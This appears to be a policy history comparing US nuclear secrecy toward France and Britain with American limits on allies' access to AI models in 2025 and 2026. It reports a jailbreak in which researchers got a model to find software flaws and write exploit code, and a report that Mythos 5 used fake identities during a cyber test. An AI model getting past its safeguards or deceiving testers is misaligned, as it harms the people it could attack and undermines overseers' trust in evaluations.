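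The embargo probably did less to delay the French hydrogen bomb than its fame suggests. Billaud, who directed the weapons design centre at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966, counted powerful American computers among the advantages his team had over the Americans of 1948. Limeil used an IBM Stretch. In June 1965 the head of the fusion group demanded all the available computing time for a new program, which he thought was the only sure way to solve the problem. Billaud removed him because he believed the team lacked the right idea and better calculations would not supply it. More computers would have eased that quarrel, but the right idea came in 1967 from a colleague's short note, which the team at first neglected.

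### Why the hydrogen bomb took until 1968

France took longer to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb than any of the four countries that did it earlier.

| Country | First atomic test | First successful hydrogen test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
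| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

Billaud counts the weaker Soviet test of 1953 and the disappointing British test of May 1957, which makes France look even slower by comparison. By either count, American secrecy cannot explain much of the difference, because China was the fastest and had no American help. Unlike France, China had worked seriously on a hydrogen bomb from the start of its programme.

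Billaud blames the French defence ministry, which controlled the money and refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research. The armed forces were fighting an expensive war in Algeria and worried that nuclear weapons would take money from conventional ones. They wanted atomic warheads soon, first for the Mirage IV bomber and then for missiles and submarines. De Gaulle confirmed this choice in May 1963. In summer 1962, when a minister mentioned 1970 as a possible date for a hydrogen test, de Gaulle had remarked that such things took a lot of time.

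By January 1966 de Gaulle had realised that China might test a hydrogen bomb before France did. "Are we going to let the Chinese get ahead of us?" he asked Alain Peyrefitte, the minister responsible for atomic research, and demanded a test by 1968 at the latest. He was convinced that his successors would give up the hydrogen bomb if France had not tested one before he left office.

De Gaulle's remarks, which Peyrefitte recorded, and the speed of the work after 1966 support Billaud's criticism of the ministry, although he had reason to blame it because his own centre had failed to find a working design. Billaud also regretted that France had not set up a way to analyse fallout from other countries' tests. In 1955 Britain had learned how the Soviet hydrogen bomb worked by analysing its debris, and no American law prevented France from doing the same with Chinese tests.

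A treaty like Britain's would still have helped a great deal. Aldermaston received blueprints of American warheads within weeks of its treaty taking effect, while Limeil spent years on designs that did not work. As a rough guess, American help might have saved France a year or two if it had begun in January 1966, when de Gaulle made the hydrogen bomb urgent. It could have saved more if cheap American designs had persuaded the ministry to want one earlier.

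### The hint from London

In 1967 the French received help from Britain. According to Billaud, Sir William Cook, who had led Britain's hydrogen bomb work at Aldermaston, talked to the French military attaché at embassy parties in London and told him the French should look for something simpler. On 19 September the attaché brought a short technical message to Paris. Four French officials discussed it, and one recognised that it matched a design Michel Carayol, a scientist at Limeil, had proposed in April.

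The message and the design confirmed each other. Billaud thinks that without Carayol's note, the French would have struggled to understand the message and might have suspected a trick. Two days later they reorganised their tests around Carayol's design, and prepared an extra device of another kind in case the British had misled them. France exploded its first hydrogen bomb over the Pacific on 24 August 1968. A second test succeeded on 8 September, and the French never tested the extra device.

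Billaud estimates that the hint saved only one or two months, because a meeting earlier in September had already put Carayol's design on the list for 1968. He thinks that without Cook's hint the team would have tried a smaller explosion first. His estimate assumes that this would have worked and would not have delayed the larger test past the summer.

Other accounts explain the French success differently. Peyrefitte wrote in 1976 that the decisive figure was Robert Dautray, a physicist the government had brought in to rescue the project, and Dautray repeated the claim in his memoirs in 2007. In 1996 the magazine *Le Nouvel Observateur* ran an article headlined "How France Stole the Secret of the H-Bomb". Billaud replies that Dautray contributed nothing before the message arrived, and that nobody stole anything because the British made the first approach. Billaud also wanted credit for himself,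 and he knew about the meeting of 19 September only from a colleague. But at a luncheon Dautray attended in October 1968, the minister for atomic research named Carayol, Billaud and Luc Dagens, another Limeil physicist, as the main scientists behind the success.

Cook's motive is less certain. Billaud has "almost no doubt" that the British government approved, hoping to bargain for entry into the Common Market, which de Gaulle was blocking. In January 1963 Macmillan had authorised his ambassador in Paris to raise nuclear cooperation for the same purpose, according to newly released papers reported in Macintyre's *The 1963 Cabinet Papers / Europe* (1994). In public, however, the foreign secretary refused to consider the idea when a member of parliament suggested in July 1966 that nuclear help for France might ease Britain's way into the Common Market, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 18 July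 1966 vol 732 c29* (1966). If the hint was a bargaining move, it failed, because de Gaulle blocked British entry again in November 1967.

Cook's government had promised not to pass on American information without permission. Aldermaston had settled on its own hydrogen bomb design in 1956, before the Americans resumed sharing, so Cook may have felt free to hint at what the British had worked out themselves. By 1967, after nine years of exchanges, it would have been hard to separate British knowledge from American.

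### The break with NATO

While its scientists were looking for a design, France left NATO's integrated military command. De Gaulle wrote to Johnson on 7 March 1966 that France valued the alliance and expected to remain a party to its treaty, but he wanted to end the arrangements that put French forces under allied command (letter reproduced in *Documents on French withdrawal from NATO*).

American nuclear policy was at most one cause of de Gaulle's withdrawal from NATO's integrated command. He had complained about how the alliance was run since September 1958, when he proposed to Eisenhower and Macmillan a new directorate for political and strategic questions. CVCE connects the proposal with his wish to keep the French nuclear force independent. The Americans would help only a force tied to NATO, and de Gaulle objected to that tie, so more generous terms might not have kept him in the command.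 But the refusals did not improve relations, which Rusk already considered bad in 1964.

Because of the withdrawal, French commanders expected to lose the short-range nuclear weapons that the United States had made available to its NATO allies. They wanted French replacements, and Billaud writes that this gave them another reason to put off the hydrogen bomb.

### Nixon's reversal

Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, concluded that the United States could not stop the French force and might as well gain from it. A stronger French force would do more to deter the Soviet Union, and the Americans would learn more about the force by helping the French. De Gaulle's resignation that April made cooperation easier.

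The French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles in December 1969. The main obstacle was Bundy's memorandum, according to a Pentagon report, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Packard to Kissinger* (Packard, 1970). A president could make exceptions to the memorandum without asking Congress. Nixon and Georges Pompidou, the new French president, reached a tacit understanding in Washington in February 1970. In March 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommended limited help with computers and missiles, according to the summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *French Nuclear History*. The administration agreed to make existing French missiles more reliable but not to help develop new ones. It also started talks on preventing nuclear accidents, where French safety methods impressed the American team, according to *Memorandum from Ronald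 I Spiers to the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (Spiers, 1973).

The French soon wanted to know about warheads. In the late summer of 1973 Robert Galley, the armed forces minister, met Kissinger secretly in California, with a cover story about a diverted plane. According to the American record of the conversation, Kissinger wanted a way round the law that he could defend at home. He said the Americans might not be able to give the French certain information, but they could criticise French plans and say "That's the wrong way." He compared it to a seminar in which the French would describe three possibilities and the Americans would comment on each.

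Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed this method, known as negative guidance, in a 1989 *Foreign Policy* article based on interviews with former officials. In 2011 the National Security Archive published documents that largely confirmed his account but dated the start of the cooperation to 1970 and 1971 rather than 1973. The archive's announcement, reprinted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 26. maj 2011* (2011), adds that officials disagreed about negative guidance and that it is unclear when the French began to receive it. Giscard d'Estaing, who became president of France in 1974, was still asking for negative guidance on submarines and multiple warheads in August 1975. That November the Americans turned down a request about warhead design because it conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act, according to the Wilson Center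 Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975).

Negative guidance was useful to France because it already had weapons laboratories and had carried out a series of tests. A country with no weapons programme would have had no plans to show Kissinger's experts. Cook's hint had worked in the same way, by telling the French which of their own designs to trust. It is doubtful that negative guidance respected the law, because Congress had restricted what Americans could tell foreigners about weapons, and telling the French that an idea was wrong also gave them information. Tertrais thinks the government may have violated the spirit of the law and at times perhaps its letter.

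### The price of American help

In June 1973 Nixon told Pompidou that his offer carried no "political price", but Kissinger wanted to make Galley "drool" for more as part of his diplomacy in Europe. In March 1974, after France had taken an independent position at an energy conference in Washington, the Pentagon planned to slow the cooperation down. The Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976* quotes Kissinger telling the defence secretary in February 1975 that they had to "dribble this out", so that the United States would seem helpful without giving up its leverage over France.

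That June, Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, authorised help with France's new submarine missile. *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* permits help with guidance, fuel and protection against nuclear explosions, but nothing that would help France aim several warheads from one missile at different targets. The French had asked for much more, including help with warhead design and the use of the Nevada test site.

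The computer embargo was the last of the old restrictions to end. In 1974 the US government advised IBM not to pursue a sale to the French weapons laboratories. The same year Kissinger told the French that he would look favourably on a request for a large computer from Control Data, one of IBM's competitors, and they ordered it. IBM found out and protested, while officials who knew only the written policy held up the export licence. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* (1976), Kissinger argued that a refusal might slow French weapons work somewhat but would not stop it, and that the French might otherwise combine several smaller American computers they already owned. According to the American record of their meeting on 17 May, Ford told Giscard that he had made the decision and only had to sort out the problem with IBM.

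There is no good figure for how much the refusals of the 1960s harmed the French program, but the 1973 talks give some idea. Jean Blancard, the French armaments chief, told the Americans that French warheads were much heavier than American ones, which limited the range of French missiles. John Foster, the American weapons expert who ran the exchanges, thought that two years of advice on missiles had already saved the French "some time and some money". France could presumably have had those savings earlier. It had also paid for its own enrichment plant, which gave it a source of weapons uranium that Washington could not cut off.

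Tertrais judges that the United States never gave France a warhead design, or anything else the French could not have developed alone, and that France stayed more independent than Britain in technology, industry and operations. In 1985 the two governments signed an agreement that widened the nuclear exchanges and brought them within American law.

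## American limits on allies' access to AI, 2025 and 2026

Forty years after Washington and Paris brought their nuclear exchanges within American law, the United States began to limit allies' access to artificial intelligence. Its main tool was export control, which it had used in the 1960s to keep powerful computers from French weapons scientists. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule on AI chips and models, which the Trump administration dropped four months later. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered one company, Anthropic, to cut off every foreign user of its two best models, and relented after 18 days. That September the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from British government testers, and in October it reportedly changed its mind.

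A country outside the United States can train its own advanced AI model, which takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Its people can also obtain the weights of an existing model, the numbers that training produces, and run it on their own computers. Or they can use hosted access, sending requests over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their most capable models to themselves, so their foreign customers depend on hosted access.

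### The AI Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025

The Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the rule's full text and cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its legal authority. The Bureau, which runs the department's export controls, put the rule into effect at once and asked for public comments afterwards, but gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it.

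The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. It also required a licence for model weights if the developer had not published them and had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train the model. The law firm Steptoe describes this as the first export control on AI model weights. The Bureau then relaxed these requirements for some countries.

| Group | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced unpublished models |
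|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | The United States and 18 others | No licence if the buyer certified that it would follow the Bureau's conditions | No licence if the recipient met security conditions |
| Middle tier | Most of the world, including 17 EU members | Licences up to a national cap, then refusal | Refusal in most cases |
| Bottom tier | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China | Refusal in most cases, as before | Refusal in most cases |

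The 18 others were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The Bureau chose them because their governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from reaching hostile countries, and because it expected their companies to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests.

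A country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined performance of 790 million units on the Bureau's scale between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice as much if its government gave Washington security assurances. A data-centre company that passed an American security review could import far more on top of the national cap, with its limit rising to about 5 billion units in a single country by 2027. But the Bureau set even this limit about a year behind the computing power it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The middle tier could therefore build many useful AI systems but would struggle to train a frontier model.

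The rule did not restrict hosted access, so a hospital in Prague or a bank in Lisbon could still use the best American models over the internet. The Bureau also exempted models with published weights, along with unpublished models less capable than the best published one, because anyone who wanted to misuse those could download an equivalent.

The Bureau's main reason for the rule was the risk of theft and diversion. It argued that every export of an advanced model, or of the chips to make one, gave hostile countries another chance to obtain the technology, and that some risk remained even with a trusted buyer in an allied country. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. It was more worried about model weights, because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere in an instant.

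The risk of theft is a stronger argument for limiting chips than for limiting model weights. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, said in October 2026 that AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If so, thieves could take the weights directly from the American developers, and restricting copies in Poland or Portugal would block only one way of stealing them. Smugglers have to move chips physically, so limiting where chips go in bulk is more likely to help.

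### The split in the European Union

The rule placed ten EU members in the top tier and 17 outside it. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17. Most were in central and eastern Europe: the three Baltic states, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Croatia. The others were Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal, Austria and Luxembourg. Fourteen of the 17 belonged to NATO, so a military alliance with the United States was not enough to qualify. Ireland, which is neutral, was in the top tier.

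Two European commissioners objected on the day of the announcement in a *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. They argued that selling chips to the EU without limits was in America's security interest, and that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". De La Feld (2025) reported that Brussels was already looking to the incoming Trump administration for a solution.

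Other objections concerned the EU's single market, in which goods and companies are supposed to move freely between members. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs) warned of "artificial divisions" in that market and of harm to the three countries' AI industries. Members of the European Parliament put a similar complaint to the Commission for a debate on 11 February.

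These complaints were well founded, because the Bureau considered where a company had its headquarters as well as where it operated. The German subsidiary of a Polish company could not use the exemption for German buyers. A French company that passed the security review could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one country outside the top tier. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, predicted that the limits would discourage leading companies from building data centres in middle-tier countries, which might then have to import the most advanced models. It suggested that Poland and the EU use the consultation period to negotiate with the new administration.

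The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told his staff not to enforce it. The Commerce Department promised to publish a formal repeal and, later, a replacement.

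The department's complaint about second-tier status was close to the Europeans' own, but it is hard to know how much their protests mattered. The announcement listed the burden on American companies first, and Kessler attacked the Biden administration's AI policies in general. The European campaign probably helped an administration that already wanted to drop the rule.

The department never enforced the rule's main requirements, so the rule did little direct harm to allies, though data-centre companies in 17 EU countries had to plan around a cap for four months. Kessler promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries. Thirteen months later the department cut off every country at once, including those in Biden's top tier.

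### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend software against attack.

The White House had already objected to an Anthropic plan to share one such model more widely. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the administration's concerns were security and computing capacity. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to create a formal process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models, but the process did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out.

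In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). The order also covered "deemed exports", which occur when someone in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreigner there, so it applied to, for example, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

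Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Amazon's cloud service, which also sold access to the models, removed them for all users in all regions, according to LBC. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

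#### The legal basis

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, tried to find out what authority Lutnick had used. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they wrote that they understood the order to be an "is informed" notice. The Commerce Department uses such notices to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without writing a rule for the whole industry. They cited a regulation on technology that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries.

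This regulation was poorly suited to an order that treated a British bank and a Chinese army unit alike. The representatives asked for the facts behind any finding of an unacceptable military intelligence risk. They also asked whether the department had skipped the public notice and interagency consultation that the law requires before the department controls a technology as "emerging". They asked whether rival models had the same abilities and whether the department had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem. They wanted answers by 26 June.

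The tool was better suited to acting quickly than to treating those affected fairly. Lutnick acted within days of a report and changed the terms by letter. But Anthropic received no details of the security concern, foreign customers had no notice, and other developers could not tell what would prompt a similar letter. Under the McMahon Act, an American scientist could at least read the law to find out which exchanges were illegal.

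#### The security concern

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers on a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should block. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), administration officials said that Amazon had raised the problem and that Anthropic had not responded seriously.

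Anthropic disputed that the problem was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that weaker models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would halt almost all new releases. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the flaws in the Amazon report, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code.

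Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the order took a useful defensive tool away from allies while denying their enemies very little, because those enemies could use other models. The government's best argument is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so a technique that got past one safeguard might have led to others that unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities. Anthropic itself said that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

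Nationality was a poor way to separate safe users from dangerous ones. The jailbreak would have worked as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. It protected the United States from misuse at home only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

#### Britain asks for an exemption

Britain had a stronger claim to an exception than most countries. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. British users still lost access to the model three days after the launch, along with everyone else.

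Sir Keir Starmer's government spent that weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that an anonymous source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of an exemption. The prediction proved correct, and the order was still in force on 17 June, when Trump and Lutnick attended the G7 summit at Évian, in France.

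Exempting British citizens would have been hard while Anthropic could not check nationality. Exempting named British organisations would have been much easier, and the Commerce Department soon made an exemption of this kind, though only for Americans.

#### The partial release and the end of the order

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. Reddie (2026) reported that he had decided the safeguards were good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share the model with the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Lutnick reserved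 the right to change the list "at any time".

Under the arrangement, a British engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again, but a British government department still needed a licence. Axios reported that losing the models had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to selected partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the American government had asked it to. This time officials got a limited release without an export order and before the model reached the public.

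Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world on 1 July. Lutnick said on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026).

Anthropic made a small technical change, training a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. That makes it hard to see why the old ones justified cutting off every foreign user.

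Anthropic also promised to give American agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended work it was already doing. Anthropic said it hoped the arrangement might become a template for international coordination, but the commitments were to the American government, with nothing comparable for Britain or the EU.

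Foreign organisations had to wait to regain Mythos 5 after the order ended. On 30 June, after the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic said that it was still working with the government to extend access to international members of Glasswing. It gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in September, by which time it had released a newer version.

### British testers and Mythos 5.1

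On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners and Fable 5.1 for general use. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, though comparable American organisations had received the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* also reported British officials' fear that American AI companies were becoming protectionist to stay in line with the Trump administration.

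The institute's work with Anthropic had gone well beyond checking finished products. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development. Testing before release gives a developer the chance to fix what the testers find. In June Anthropic had cited the institute's work as evidence that Fable 5 was safe, so the company and its American customers had also benefited from that work.

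Anthropic did not explain the decision or, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), link it to the institute's July report that Mythos 5 had used fake identities during a cyber test. The report might suggest that the company was avoiding further scrutiny by the institute. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute was still working closely with the company.

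By late September, pressure from Washington looked like a better explanation. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, and quoted the justification "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had kept a model from the institute for the second time in a month.

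Accounts differ on whether the White House gave an order or made a request. Butcher says an order led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes a request to developers, though both articles draw on *The Telegraph*. A request seems more likely, since nobody has reported a licence requirement or a legal notice like the one in June. It is also unclear whether the White House had intervened by 1 September. Officials could have asked Anthropic privately before the launch, or the company could have guessed what they wanted after its experience in June.

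A White House request would have been enough to stop American developers from sharing a model with Britain, even when the law allowed it. Refusing was risky because Anthropic had lost its best models for 18 days that summer, and Lutnick had shown that he could repeat the order with a letter. A request also left Britain with no published rule to challenge or amend.

*The Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position, and that American developers could again give the institute early access to new models without getting into trouble with the administration. Butcher, citing the same newspaper, says the reversal covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credits it to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

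Britain had spent six weeks regaining access it had treated as routine, and the reversal did not guarantee that this access would continue. The companies can still decide which models to share and when, and the White House can ask them to stop again.

### What allies did about it

The allies mostly responded by asking Washington for better terms. The EU protested against the Diffusion Rule, and the next US administration withdrew it, largely for its own reasons. Britain asked for an exemption in June 2026 and got nothing. Narayan's lobbying in the autumn seems to have worked, but he asked only for access that Britain had already had, and only for one institute.

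Britain's other measures were still plans in October 2026. Butcher reported on 11 October that Narayan would announce changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill the next day. The changes would tighten the rules on when companies that run essential services must report AI-related security breaches. The government also planned more help for businesses facing AI-enabled attacks and wanted to use frontier AI to protect its own departments.

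The last plan could make Britain more dependent on the United States, because the strongest models are American. If departments rely on one for their defences, another order like the one in June could weaken them all at the same time. *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), a University of Surrey press release on a white paper, makes a similar point about essential services. It argues that the June order proved Washington can withdraw a model by decree, just as frontier AI is becoming more important to attackers and defenders of computer networks.

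Some commentators concluded that Britain needed its own models. Stan wrote in June that the refused exemption had strengthened the case for them. The Surrey white paper was more cautious and called sovereign control of AI a complex problem.

The June shutdown lasted 18 days and the institute's exclusion about six weeks, too short a time for any country to have trained a replacement model. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2025 that training an advanced model took thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. An ally would have to build its own model and maintain it for years as insurance, keeping it close enough to the best American models to be worth using if it lost access to them.

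Models that allies trained themselves might also be subject to American control. Under the Diffusion Rule, the United States claimed authority over the weights of the most advanced unpublished models trained abroad, if the developer had used controlled chips made with American technology. French and British companies would have qualified for an exemption because their countries were in the top tier, but Polish companies would usually have needed a licence to send such weights abroad. The rule is no longer in force, but a future administration could claim similar authority.

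The EU had begun to address its dependence on foreign chips before any of these restrictions, when the European Parliament adopted legislation in 2023 to boost the EU's chip industry. Parliament's briefing on the Diffusion Rule mentioned that law as background, but the members' question to the Commission was about equal access to American chips.

Analysts in London doubted that the restrictions would achieve much even for the United States. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that tighter limits on valuable technology would not fully prevent its spread, and that stopping a model just before release did nothing to slow the research behind it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, traced the June order partly to a disagreement over a perceived security flaw.

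Britain's most ambitious proposal was to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common international safety standards. Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister, described the plan to the United Nations. Such standards might give allies an agreed role in testing American models, but only if the United States accepted them. Trump had argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves, and had recently presided in Washington as AI companies signed a self-regulation pact.

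## Whether restricting AI knowledge among allies would repeat the nuclear pattern

The nuclear history supports a warning about keeping AI from allies. When the United States withholds a technology, its allies accept the restriction, ask for exceptions, and then build the technology anyway, later and at greater expense. A rival gets what it needs from spies, published reports and its own work. The United States therefore loses goodwill and barely slows its rival.

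Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common in Washington. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites a commission that advised Congress in 2024 to fund a Manhattan Project-style race for advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the comparison is a useful reminder of how few people make the dangerous decisions. But a president orders a nuclear strike directly, whereas an AI company releases a powerful general-purpose model to the public, and other people may later misuse it.

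AI companies want foreign customers, whereas in 1946 no American company sold bomb secrets to Britain. When the United States restricts AI, allied banks, hospitals and software firms lose a working product, and American developers lose sales. The developers therefore have a reason to lobby against restrictions, which nuclear contractors hardly had.

### What a government can withhold

The United States can withhold from an ally the use of a model, the model's weights, or the knowledge of how to train one. Each restriction affects the ally differently.

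| Withheld from the ally | What the ally loses | What it could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | The service, immediately | Another company's model, or published weights on its own computers |
| Model weights | Newer versions, but not copies it already holds | Published weights, usually of a less capable model |
| Knowledge of how to train a model | Time and money | Published papers, experienced staff and its own experiments |

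Withdrawing hosted access takes effect faster than other restrictions, as the American order of June 2026 showed. The British scientists who left Los Alamos could write a manual on the bomb from memory, whereas a company that loses hosted access has learned how to use the model but hardly anything about how to build one.

Model weights are the hardest thing to take back once shared. Penney's team knew how the Nagasaki bomb worked and still spent years learning to make its parts. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can skip that work, because the weights are the finished product of training. Running them still takes suitable chips and competent engineers. Tacit knowledge matters again for training a better model, so an ally that received only the weights would have a very good model that slowly went out of date.

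Training methods spread through papers and people. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an account of how it trained its R1 model. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is based in London. Some of its British staff presumably know as much about training a frontier model as Penney knew about bombs, though they work for an American company.

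The McMahon Act mainly restricted knowledge. American AI policy in 2025 and 2026 restricted chips, weights and the use of models, but did not make training methods secret. A law making them secret would be hard to enforce, because much of the knowledge is already public and American developers employ many foreigners. Unlike the McMahon Act, the AI restrictions leave allies free to learn, but can deny them the equipment to apply what they learn.

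Chips would be the main obstacle for an ally trying to develop advanced AI on its own. Britain came out of the war with a claim on the Congo's uranium and an industry that could build reactors. Today's best AI chips are mostly American designs that a Taiwanese company manufactures with Dutch machines, and no ally could reproduce that supply chain within a few years. Britain would have been in a similar position in 1946 if the Americans had controlled all the ore and the machinery for processing it.

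### Whether allies would comply

Nuclear secrecy depended partly on allies' cooperation. The United States and Britain agreed in 1957 to keep nuclear information from France, and British officials had to honour the agreement. Restrictions on hosted AI need no such cooperation because they apply to American companies. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June order. None of those governments could refuse the order.

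But their citizens and companies can go elsewhere. After 1946 Britain had no other supplier of plutonium technology, whereas a British company that loses an American model can download a Chinese one. Governments would hesitate to rely on Chinese models to defend their networks, and in June most customers could probably make do with the American models that remained on sale. A longer cutoff covering several developers would give customers more reason to switch, which would help the Chinese companies it was meant to hold back.

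Allied governments have complained but so far stayed close to Washington. They have lost goodwill toward it, but in 2026 they had few ways to act on that. Brookings describes Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and supply chains. The EU joined in late June 2026, around the time of the order against Anthropic, after initial opposition from France. According to Brookings, middle powers still line up behind Washington by default, despite growing suspicion, because they have not built a framework of their own.

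### How Chinese developers get around the controls

China is the main rival that the American controls target. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones, but probably by months rather than years, and Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

American officials attribute much of this to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns in the title of an advisory, as the NSA gives it. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that the companies had sent millions of requests to American models since late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a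 supplement". Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Fable 5.

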